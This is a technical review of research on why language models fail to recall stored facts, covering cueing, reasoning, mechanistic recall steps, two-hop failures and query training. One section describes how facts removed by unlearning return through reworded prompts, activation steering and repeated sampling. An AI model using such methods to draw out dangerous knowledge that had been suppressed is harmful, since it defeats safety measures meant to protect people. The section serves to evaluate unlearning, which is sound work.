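A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't give A when asked about B, a failure called the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of stored facts and both reversed questions for 74%. Both directions use the same pass rule, so the unequal pass marks can't explain the difference. The correct answer in the storage tasks is the same name as in the direct questions, which could favour that direction, but the pattern remained when Calderon and colleagues included facts that had failed the storage test.

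The difference disappears when the questions are multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. Models can therefore pick out many correct answers that they fail to produce. This is the study's strongest evidence for a failure of recall, because it doesn't depend on how storage is defined.

Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link between the two names in both directions. A simpler explanation could also fit: a model that can only get from a band to its bassist can check each band in turn when the options include "Love and Money". Under either explanation, the fact is stored and the reversed question fails to retrieve it. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2, perhaps because a model that lists candidate bands can check them in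 the same way.

Models can also guess correctly on multiple-choice tests. In their study of words and definitions, Xia and colleagues removed the right word from the options and left in a wrong word that partly fitted the definition. Models chose this decoy 28 to 41% of the time. When the right word was restored, models chose the right word 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Recognition therefore reflects more than the fit between an option and the definition, but a single correct choice is weak evidence that the model has stored the fact.

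Recognition may also need less learning than recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as cures for made-up diseases. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When the models were trained further on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answers much faster than the ability to confirm them. A model that recognises an answer but can't produce it may have seen the fact too few times. The memory is then weak rather than blocked, and more training on the fact might help as much as a better cue.

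After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed answer, the models produced only the new answer but often confirmed both the old answer and the new one. A recognition test can therefore give a model credit for an outdated fact.

### One fact, several formats

The distinction between stored and unreachable facts assumes that a model has one record of each fact, which different questions may or may not reach. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this assumption across 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, using 230 facts in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences and multiple choice. If all the formats used one record, a model that got a fact right in one format should also get it right in the others once it could handle those formats, but this didn't happen in 47.9% of 1,031 testable cases.

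They then searched other trained models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. In OLMo 2 7B, removing such a set for the official languages of countries reduced accuracy on the chosen fact and format by 29 to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. Because the search rewarded this selectivity, the result shows that separable sets exist but not that the formats share nothing.

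A model that completes a Wikipedia passage but fails a bare question may have learned the fact only for the passage format. WikiProfile would give the same results if the model had a single record for both formats and the question failed to retrieve it, but the two problems would need different repairs. A better prompt can't retrieve a record that the model never formed for questions, although it may lead the model to the one it formed for passages.

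Elhelo and colleagues found signs of this when they let models reason before answering. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the components for a question's own format cut accuracy by 20 to 72% without reasoning, but only by 12 to 30% with it. Removing the components for another format cut accuracy more with reasoning (11 to 31%) than without it (at most 8%). Reasoning apparently lets the model use what it has learned in several formats.

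### Supplying the first token of the answer

A shorter cue reveals less of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) began the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of general-knowledge questions. Their main results cover only answers of at least two tokens, so the cue was never the whole answer.

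The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and 40 to 50% in all but the three weakest models. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, so starting the reply isn't enough by itself to correct the errors.

Still, even one token gives information. Sok and colleagues point out that a model given "P" as the start of the host city of the 1900 Olympics can guess Paris. As a control, they paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and ran each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's. The model had rated the two tokens about equally likely, and the correct one was not among its main candidates. If the cue only narrowed the choice, the model should be equally confident continuing from either token. The four models they tested were more confident after the correct token in 60 to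 67% of questions, where chance is 50%.

This is good evidence that the models had stored something about some of these answers. The preference is modest, though, and it doesn't show what fraction of the rescued answers came from memory.

In another comparison, Llama-3.1 8B attempted each question 16 times with reasoning but no cue. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the first token had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. The two methods therefore tend to correct the same errors, although one of the 16 attempts could also be right by luck.

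Many of these errors were near misses. The cue fixed about two thirds of the errors where the correct first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third of those where that token had ranked below the top thousand.

### Words on the tip of the tongue

Xia and colleagues used a stricter test, giving the first letter as a cue only after 21 failures. The gain was 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese, where the cue was the first character.

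They also tested whether the models were building words from the cue and the definition. When the cue was the first letter of an invented word, the models produced that word in none of 1,600 English cases. When the cue was the first letter of a real but incorrect word, the models sometimes produced that word, but they produced the right word 2.0 to 2.9 times as often when given its own first letter. These results show that the models were reaching stored words, either by direct retrieval or by a constrained search.

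In the same test on 300 facts that weren't about words, the cue rescued only 2.0% of failures, compared with 63% for English words. This seems to conflict with Sok and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that they counted every question a model got wrong once, including those it would sometimes get right on another attempt. The set of non-word facts also included arithmetic, where the first part of an answer may do little to bring out the rest. The higher rescue rates therefore shouldn't be applied to facts that a model repeatedly fails to produce.

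The models' own reports didn't help to show whether a word was stored. Xia and colleagues let the models report that a word was on the tip of their tongue, and these reports were about equally common for words the models could later recognise and words they couldn't (odds ratio 1.06, 95% interval 0.75 to 1.50).

### Better recall without new facts

Reasoning can also raise recall when a question needs only one fact. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with reasoning on and off, allowing up to 100 attempts per question. Reasoning increased the number of questions the models answered correctly at least once, and in some comparisons nearly doubled it.

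Part of the gain did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy helped less, so the model evidently used the extra computation. On the harder set, the benefit shrank once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

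Related facts accounted for most of the rest of the gain. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. Adding the remaining facts to the prompt, with reasoning switched off, recovered most of the gain, so the facts the model generated had in effect served as cues. Generating cues this way is risky because reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

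Reasoning leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't add stored facts, although it can improve a guess. Reinforcement learning does change them, so it's necessary to check what the model learns. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions directly and rewarded them only for right answers. They removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions. Across three models and three question sets, accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1 8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4%.

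To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Of the Natural Questions items that the model initially got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct answers in the sample, and 6 to 13% of those with none. Given 256 attempts, the untrained models could answer almost as many questions as the trained ones. Training therefore seems mainly to make correct answers more likely when the model already gave them occasionally.

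Some of the improvement could come from learning what kind of answer the test expects. Ordinary supervised training on the same questions should teach this too, so its gains help estimate the size of this effect. On Natural Questions, supervised training slightly lowered accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B and raised it by less than 3 points in the other two models, while reinforcement learning raised it by 13 to 16 points in all three. On PopQA, which asks about less famous subjects, supervised training achieved about three quarters or more of the gain from reinforcement learning. The evidence that reinforcement learning improves recall is therefore much stronger on Natural Questions.

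Neither method helped on SimpleQA, where the models began with less than 6% of answers right. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional right answer to reward. In the other question sets, the hardest questions, those with no right answer in 128 samples, made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Some right answers still appeared during the many attempts made in training, and rewarding them made them more common.

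### Facts that unlearning was meant to remove

Developers sometimes train a model further to remove private or dangerous information, which is called unlearning. They then have to show that the model has lost the information, but a wrong answer to the original question is poor evidence of that.

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that supposedly forgotten facts came back when the researchers reworded the prompt, without any change to the weights. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that standard unlearning suppressed the usual wording of an answer much more than the fact itself, which may explain why the facts came back. Many evaluations check only the model's most likely answer, but *Leak@k* (2025) shows that a model that passes this check can still reveal the fact when it answers repeatedly.

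In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), researchers steered a model that had unlearned a set of facts, and the model recovered some of them. To steer it, they used the change in another model's internal vectors after that model unlearned different facts, so the steering couldn't have supplied the recovered facts. Steering with random vectors recovered much less. This is evidence that unlearning had at least partly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

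Not every unlearning method fails this way. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes two methods, RMU and NPO, as erasure because prompts and other cues didn't recover the knowledge. A test of the models' internal vectors gave the same result as for facts the models had never learned. But the paper acknowledges that light retraining can bring some of the knowledge back. Erasure in this sense means that known cues don't recover the knowledge. That may be enough for a model people can only use through an interface, but not for one whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

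If a model uses partly separate parameters for different question formats, as Elhelo and colleagues found, training it to forget a fact when asked an open question may leave it able to pick the right answer in multiple choice. An evaluation therefore has to cover several formats, allow repeated attempts and let the model reason.

### Judging a wrong answer

A wrong answer to one question shows only that the question failed to elicit the fact. A user can also reverse the question, ask it a few dozen times, let the model reason before answering, and offer the answer among plausible alternatives. If the software allows it, the user can start the reply with the answer's first token. Running the same checks on similar but invented facts shows how often the model succeeds by guessing. If it does no better on the real fact, the checks provide no evidence that it stored that fact.

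Repeated failures don't prove that the fact is missing either. After reinforcement learning, models answered some questions they had got wrong 128 times in a row, although a few of those answers may have been guesses. It is safer to report which cues failed and how many attempts the model had than to say the model doesn't know. This matters most for dangerous knowledge, where a single successful cue is enough to cause harm.

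None of these tests can show that an attention query was at fault. A first token or a line of reasoning adds text, and the model computes new queries, keys and values together. The added token can also help the model choose between answers after all the lookups are finished. In Sok and colleagues' tests, a correct start was already among the model's likely first tokens for 43% of Llama-3.1 8B's errors. In these cases the model may have retrieved the right answer and then preferred another. Stored facts also depend on feed-forward layers, which do lookups without attention queries, so a failure there could look the same in these tests.

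## Finding the step at which factual recall failed

Recalling a single fact takes several lookups, some in feed-forward layers and some in attention. Each lookup has its own query, keys and values, so recall of a stored fact can fail at several points, and a bad query means something different at each one.

### From a name to a sport

A model should continue the prompt "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of" with "basketball". Bryant is the subject, "plays the sport of" expresses the relation, and "basketball" is the attribute. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) divides the recall of such a fact into three steps. First, early feed-forward layers add facts about Bryant to the residual stream at the last token of his name (enrichment). Attention then brings the relation to the reading position, here the final "of". Finally,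 attention heads at "of" extract the attribute from the enriched vector at "Bryant".

| Step | Query | Keys | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Residual stream at "Bryant" | Fixed, in the feed-forward weights | Fixed, in the feed-forward weights |
| Relation | Formed at "of" | Formed at "plays" and "sport" | What the question asks for |
| Extraction | Formed at "of", now with the relation | Formed at "Bryant" and the other tokens | What each head reads from the enriched vector |

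The vector at "Bryant" can't depend on the later words "plays the sport of", so the feed-forward layers have to add many facts there at once, such as his team and his country. If the relation came first, as in "The sport of Kobe Bryant is", the layers could in principle add only the sport.

The extraction step strains the comparison with a search. In the locker example, each code had its own token, and the query chose among them. Here "basketball" and "Lakers" are both in one vector, behind a single key in each head. Write $a$ for the share of attention a head gives to "Bryant", $o$ for the vector it would add to the residual stream at full attention, and $u$ for the direction that raises a particular word's score. Leaving out normalisation, the head adds

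$$a\,(o \cdot u_{\text{basketball}}) \quad \text{and} \quad a\,(o \cdot u_{\text{Lakers}})$$

to the scores of the two words. The ratio between these doesn't depend on $a$, so the head's query can't favour one attribute over the other. The choice has to come from heads with different value weights. Suppose one head would add 4 to "basketball" at full attention, and another would add 4 to "Lakers". If good queries give the two heads attention shares of 0.9 and 0.2, "basketball" leads by 2.8. If poor queries give them shares of 0.3 and 0.6, "Lakers" leads by 1.2. Comparing attention across tokens won't reveal such a failure. The investigator has to compare what each head writes.

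### Evidence for the three steps

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021) on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model answered correctly. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen words in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the last token before information about the subject.

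The logit lens is a way to see what a vector contains by passing it straight through the model's output layer and looking at which words score highest. When it was applied to the vector at the subject's last token in the upper layers, almost half of the top 50 words also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. Removing the output of ten early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 reduced this proportion by about 88%, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30%.

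For 68% of the prompts given to GPT-2, the answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention layer at the last token, compared with 31% for feed-forward layers. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th at the subject, so attention selects it from many others. When the heads received subject vectors taken from before enrichment, extraction fell by up to half.

Attention heads also store some of the knowledge. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked the subject to the attribute. In these cases, the value step supplies part of the fact instead of just carrying it.

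### An answer that adds up

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found a less selective process in Pythia-2.8B. The paper split each head's contribution to the answer's score by the tokens it came from. Some heads, called subject heads, read little besides the subject and extract the same attributes whatever the question, so one of them still raises the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads read the relation. When the question is about an athlete's sport, they raise the scores of many sports, regardless of the athlete. Other heads do both, and feed-forward layers also raise the scores of words that fit the relation.

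"Basketball" wins because it gets support from both sides, as in this invented example.

| Added to the score of | Basketball | Lakers | Tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 |

With both contributions, "basketball" has a 91% probability among the three words. With the subject heads alone, it has 49%, the same as "Lakers".

On this account, an answer that fits Bryant but not the question suggests that the relation's contribution failed, while the wrong sport suggests that the subject's did. Neither failure has to involve a bad query at the subject. Relation heads raise the logits of sports without looking anything up about Bryant, so restoring the subject heads' queries would not fix a failure in the relation heads. Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the right word was among the model's top ten, so they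 did not test this interpretation on serious errors.

### Enrichment errors and extraction errors

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied errors in three models, using about 80,000 prompts. For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the output of every feed-forward layer at the subject's last token. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they called it an extraction error, because the model seemed to have retrieved the fact and then failed to select it. Otherwise they called it an enrichment error.

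| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 25,204 | 10,277 | 8,646 |
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Enrichment errors | 22.1% (about 5,600) | 30.2% (about 9,400) | 67.3% (about 16,000) |
| Extraction errors | 77.9% (about 19,800) | 69.8% (about 21,700) | 32.7% (about 7,800) |

The cut-off is easy to meet. In Llama-2 the top 1% contains 320 words, and the answer can reach it in any of 32 layers. If the answer's rank were random and independent in each layer, it would pass more than a quarter of the time. A model that only recognises a name as a city's might also raise the ranks of many country names, including the right one. So in some of the extraction errors, the model probably never retrieved the fact.

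The logit lens can also miss information that the model has. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) applied it to 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B could state. At the end of a phrase that referred to the answer indirectly, such as "the country of citizenship of" and a name, the answer was among the top ten words at most 0.1% of the time across layers 8 to 26. The top ten is a much stricter cut-off than the top 1%.

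Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J had more enrichment errors because it had learned fewer facts. This explanation is doubtful because Pythia answered slightly fewer questions correctly (25% against 27%) but had less than half GPT-J's share of enrichment errors.

They also tested the division between enrichment and extraction errors by swapping outputs between runs. They added random noise to the subject's input vectors until the model preferred the right answer to the wrong one, then restored individual outputs from the failed run. Early feed-forward outputs at the subject contributed most to bringing back enrichment errors, while upper attention outputs at the last token contributed most for extraction errors. This supports a real difference between the two groups. But random noise can't supply a missing fact, and it may work by weakening the wrong answer, so the noisy runs are a poor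 substitute for matched successful ones.

Noise made the model prefer the right answer in 55% of trials for extraction errors and 14% for enrichment errors. The model's uncertainty is less useful for telling the two apart. Its average entropy was 4.54 for enrichment errors and 4.76 for extraction errors, although the paper's text describes the model as less certain when it makes enrichment errors.

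### From the type of error to the fault

An enrichment error often means that the weights lack the fact, but a feed-forward layer can also fail to retrieve a fact that its weights contain. The layer's keys and values are fixed, so if it retrieves a fact in one prompt but not in another, the difference must come from its query, which is the residual stream at the subject. An unusual spelling of Bryant's name could cause such a failure. At the final "of", the same failure looks like a fault in the attention keys or values, because the heads there compute both from the vector at "Bryant".

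An extraction error leaves all three parts of the attention lookup under suspicion:

- The query at "of" may lack the relation, so the heads that read sports don't attend to "Bryant".
- The key at "Bryant" may match poorly even though the sport is in the vector. When Dinh and colleagues swapped only the keys in factual prompts, recall failed in this way with the values intact.
- The heads may attend to "Bryant" but read the wrong attribute from it, which is a fault in the value.

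Yu and colleagues swapped whole attention outputs, so their counts don't show how many extraction errors began with a bad query.

Putting the same name first in two prompts provides a simple control, as does putting the same document before different questions. If both prompts begin with "Kobe Bryant" and only one succeeds, the difference must come from the later words, including their effect on the final query, because enrichment and the keys at the name are the same in both. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals. It doesn't prove that the successful run got the sport from "Bryant", because feed-forward layers at later tokens can also supply facts.

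### Enrichment in newer models

The enrichment step works differently in some newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributes more to recall at the subject's last token than feed-forward layers do. Enrichment in these models therefore includes attention lookups, so a bad query can arise at the subject's name.

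Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined 2,000 correct answers each from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They froze the subject's vector at one layer, so that all later layers received the same version, and looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the right answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, so enrichment usually finishes early.

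Hochman and colleagues then searched for the smallest set of layers that the subject's vector had to pass through, feeding the other layers vectors from a different subject. In most cases, no single layer was enough, and 33% of the sets in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. In about 80% of cases, a second set of mostly deeper layers was also enough, though they don't know whether the model uses these backups in normal runs.

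The subject's finished vector was often not enough to produce the right answer. When the researchers supplied it to all the later layers but used another subject's vectors in the earlier ones, the answer was wrong in 45% of cases in Llama and 56% in Qwen. Later tokens evidently also read the subject's vector before it is finished. Restoring the vector at one layer can therefore leave the answer wrong even if only enrichment failed, so an investigator should restore it across a range of layers before ruling out an enrichment failure. The study covers only correct answers, so it gives no new count of enrichment and extraction errors.

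### A query formed too late

Questions that need two stored facts give the clearest example of a query formed too late. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model must identify John Lennon, the bridge entity, before it can look up his wife. The model has to get both facts from its weights, whereas Kale and colleagues put both in the prompt.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built a set of 82,020 such questions and tested six models. They removed questions that a model could answer from only part of the prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They then collected the questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately.

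The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find out when a vector identified Lennon. They inserted the vector into another prompt that led the model to describe whatever the vector represented. At the token "Imagine", the description named the bridge in 41 to 78% of cases, usually with vectors from early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the last token. A logit-lens analysis in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same order in a model trained for the task, with layer 5 as the boundary between the two lookups.

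In all six models, when the answer was right, feed-forward layers at the last token introduced it more often than attention did. The second lookup may therefore often happen in a feed-forward layer, with the residual stream at the last token as its query. If Lennon reaches that token at layer 20 but the weights linking him to Yoko Ono are in layer 10, the query is correct but the layer with those weights has already run. Swapping only attention queries could miss this fault.

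Back-patching makes a late query available to earlier layers. The researcher records a token's vector at a later layer, such as layer 20, then reruns the same prompt and inserts the vector at the same token in an earlier layer, such as layer 8. The layers in between then process it again. The table shows the share of failures that back-patching corrected.

| Model | Failures tested | Back-patch at the end of the first description ("Imagine") | Back-patch at the last token |
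|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

A failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has up to 496 pairs. If each pair independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding by luck, 39% of failures would count as corrected. Lucky corrections are probably much rarer than that, because a pair would have to produce a specific answer such as "Yoko Ono" by chance, and neighbouring layers tend to give similar results. Still, the percentages don't measure how well a back-patch chosen in advance would work.

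The evidence on timing is also mixed. The bridge first appeared later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. In Llama 3 8B, it first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures and 8.9 in successes. A second pass through the same layers could also strengthen a faint signal or change its form, so a successful back-patch doesn't prove that the original query was late.

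### Too weak, or never delivered

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) divided the same kind of failure into two groups, according to whether the model could use the second fact in any other two-hop question about the same bridge. The table shows how often Patchscopes found each piece of information in Llama 3 8B, and the average layer at which the bridge first appeared at the last token.

| | Correct answers | Fails here, works elsewhere | Never works |
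|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge at the end of the first description | 63% | 75% | 49% |
| Bridge at the last token | 68% (layer 13) | 60% (layer 10) | 18% (layer 21) |
| Second relation at the last token | 67% | 49% | 28% |

For the failures that worked elsewhere, Yao and colleagues propose that the bridge reaches the last token too weakly to trigger the second lookup. Back-patching corrected more of these failures than copying the bridge from the first description did. For the failures that never worked, they propose that the bridge doesn't reach the last token, and copying it there usually worked better than back-patching. In attention terms, the query is weak in the first group and is missing a part in the second.

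A late bridge could explain the failures in the second group but not the first, at least in Llama, where the first group's bridge arrived earlier than in correct answers. The evidence that the bridge was weak is indirect, though, because it comes from the bridge's presence and the success of back-patching, not from a measurement of its strength. The second relation was also harder to find in Llama's first group, so those queries may have lacked "spouse" more than "Lennon". Qwen2.5-7B showed no such difference.

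All these figures depend on Patchscopes, which can miss information the model uses. When Hochman and colleagues applied it to correct single-fact answers, it recovered the subject's full name along only 9 to 13% of the usual paths. A bridge may therefore be present even when Patchscopes doesn't recover it.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that the model has to find the bridge first. They used Patchscopes on questions that need up to four facts. The table gives the average layer at which each item first appeared when Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

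| Facts needed | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 |

When a question required four facts, the answer appeared before even the first bridge. Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall likely answers directly from the wording of the question, and that deeper attention layers then select one. They attribute failures to models recalling too little about the later facts early on, or selecting poorly afterwards.

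This doesn't overturn the account of two-hop questions, which showed no inversion. The model also may not use an answer that appears early. Disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens had a strong effect in GPT-J, but in Llama 3, the model with the clearest inversion, it had a much weaker effect than disturbing the subject. For longer chains, however, the order in which entities become readable is poor evidence of the order in which the model looks them up.

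More direct evidence that two-hop answers depend on the bridge comes from Yao and colleagues, who replaced the bridge at the last token. For example, in a question about the currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower, they replaced France with China. The answer changed to match the new bridge in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B.

### A bridge in the wrong form

The bridge is both the result of the first lookup and the starting point of the second. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, suggest that a vector suited to producing the word "Lennon" may be poorly suited to looking up facts about him.

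They trained four models on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the individual facts and could combine them when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance on new combinations, even after training on 450 worked examples. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar gap for invented people. Its models almost always failed to give the birthday of a held-out person's friend, even when they had learned both who the friend was and the friend's birthday.

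Balesni and colleagues tested lateness directly by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, so that the two lookups could happen in the right order. Performance stayed close to chance. They also point out that if order were the only obstacle, facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time. Lateness therefore can't be the main cause of these failures. The models did better when only the first fact was invented, answering about 20% of two-hop questions correctly, so the obstacle can sometimes be overcome.

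Experiments on small transformers support the idea that the first lookup can produce a vector in the wrong form for the next one. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), a model couldn't use that vector for the next lookup when the combination of facts was new. Adding training sequences that map each bridge entity to itself restored this ability.

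Shi tested the idea in larger models by training them on a changed fact, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models repeated the new fact at least 97% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that depended on it, such as who the head of state of that person's country is. In a quarter to just over half of the errors, they gave the bridge entity ("Japan") as the answer.

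In the failed runs, Shi replaced the vector at the end of the bridge description with the one the original model produces for "This is about Japan". On fill-in versions of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Using the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The swap repairs the keys and values that the description provides to the last token, so the fault began before the final query.

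Researchers can also use training to compare different forms of the bridge at the same layer. When Shi trained the bridge to resemble the entity as the model reads it in a sentence, accuracy across three models was 62 to 71%. Training it toward the direction that makes the model say the entity's name gave 22 to 23%. Using the input vector for the name as the target did little better (25 to 27%), but using a vector taken just before the model repeated a name from the prompt gave 49 to 67%. A vector can therefore serve both as an output and as the start of another lookup, provided it also represents the entity as the model reads it.

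These failures occurred after retraining, and the bridge often still resembled the old country. They show that a bridge can be wrong without being late, but natural failures may have other causes.

### Telling the explanations apart

Back-patching changes too much at once to show which explanation is correct. A better experiment would start with natural failures in which the model knows both facts, then make one change at a time.

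| Change in the failed run | Explanation it supports if the answer recovers |
|---|---|
| Move the bridge vector to an earlier layer, rescaled to the usual length there | The bridge came too late |
| Strengthen the bridge's direction without changing the layer | The signal was too weak |
| Copy the bridge from the first description to the last token at the same layer | The bridge never reached the last token |
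| Replace the bridge with the vector for "This is about John Lennon", at the same layer and strength | The bridge had the wrong form |

The last change also supplies a bridge that was missing or wrong, so its success suggests that the form was the problem only if the description had already identified Lennon and the other three changes fail. The researcher should use separate questions to choose the layers, and repeat each change with the vector of an unrelated person. To test whether the model needed the bridge, the researcher can replace Lennon with someone else in successful runs. If the answer stays "Yoko Ono", the model recalled it directly.

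Researchers should also report the results for each question separately, because different failures may have different causes. If strengthening the bridge corrects the answers to some questions and moving it corrects others, an average would make both explanations seem only partly right.

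## Choosing a remedy and judging what its success shows

The right repair depends on where the lookup failed.

| Verdict | Repair through the prompt | Repair inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | Add the text, or restore what the software cut | Train the fact into the weights |
| Weak key | Rewrite the entry so that it names what it is about | Correct the key |
| Competing keys | Remove the rivals, or mark them as outdated | Lower the rivals' scores |
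| Poor query | Reword the question, or have the model write out an intermediate step | Adjust the queries |

If the key for Ben's code is weak because his name is far away, the user can rewrite the entry as "Ben's locker code is 42". If the query is poor, writing out an intermediate step may help. A model that fails on "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" can first write down who the performer is. The next lookup can then use the name "John Lennon" from the first layer on, because it is already in the text.

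Rewording a question that follows the document changes the queries but not the document's keys, while moving the question to the front changes both. A better answer after moving the question therefore doesn't show whether the query or the keys were weak.

### Training the queries on one document

Bansal and colleagues developed query-only test-time training, which adapts a model's query matrices to one long prompt before the model answers:

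1. Run the model over the prompt once, and store all keys and values.
2. Pick a random stretch of the prompt (128 tokens in the main experiments).
3. Have the model predict each token of the stretch from the tokens before it, using the stored keys and values.
4. Take a gradient step that makes these predictions better, changing only the query matrices.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 (32 times in the main experiments), then answer the question.

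Training all the weights would change the keys and values, so the model would have to reread the prompt after every step. By their estimate, one step of this training on a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes as much compute as generating 120,000 tokens. When the model reuses stored keys and values, $N$ steps on stretches of $k$ tokens take about as much compute as generating $2Nk$ tokens, which was 8,192 tokens in the main experiments.

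### Which way a step moves the query

The argument for the method starts from a simpler loss, $-\log a_t$, which is small when the target's attention share $a_t$ is large. Since $-\log a_t = -s_t + \log \sum_i e^{s_i}$, its gradient for fixed keys is

$$\nabla_q(-\log a_t) = \frac{\mu - k_t}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \mu = \sum_i a_i k_i$$

The first term contributes the target's key $k_t$, and the second contributes $\mu$, the average of all keys weighted by attention. A step of size $\eta$ goes against the gradient:

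$$q_{\text{new}} = q + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,(k_t - \mu)$$

The query therefore moves towards the target's key and away from the average key. In the locker example, one step with $\eta = 1$ changes the weak query (0, 0.5, 0, 1) to about (−0.42, 1.35, −0.42, 1) and raises the share of Ben's code from 58% to 95%. The number for "code" stays the same because all three keys have the same value there.

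However, the algorithm doesn't use this loss. It trains on predicting the prompt's own text, which doesn't identify the target. If $g$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the head's output $o$, then

$$\nabla_q L = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_i a_i \,\big(g \cdot (v_i - o)\big)\, k_i$$

A training step moves the query towards entries whose values would improve the prediction, but each entry's pull is proportional to the attention it already gets. The buried entries that the method is meant to help the model retrieve therefore have little pull, for example when their share of attention is 0.1%. The random stretch may also be unrelated to the question. Experiments are needed to show whether this training finds the helpful change to the query that the derivation shows to exist.

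### Bugs, bank logs and benchmarks

Bansal and colleagues built two tasks in which the evidence stays the same while the surrounding text grows. In one, the model had to find a one-line bug they had inserted into a large code repository. In the other, it had to find and classify a single error, such as an overdrawn account or a payment applied twice, in a log of bank transfers. The table compares query training with written reasoning in Qwen3-4B. Attention in the table means the share of attention on the relevant tokens, averaged over all heads.

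| Task and prompt length | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: attention | Query training: accuracy | Query training: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 512 tokens | 50.0% | 0.64 | 45.7% | 0.58 |
| Code, 2,050 | 21.6% | 0.38 | 41.6% | 0.51 |
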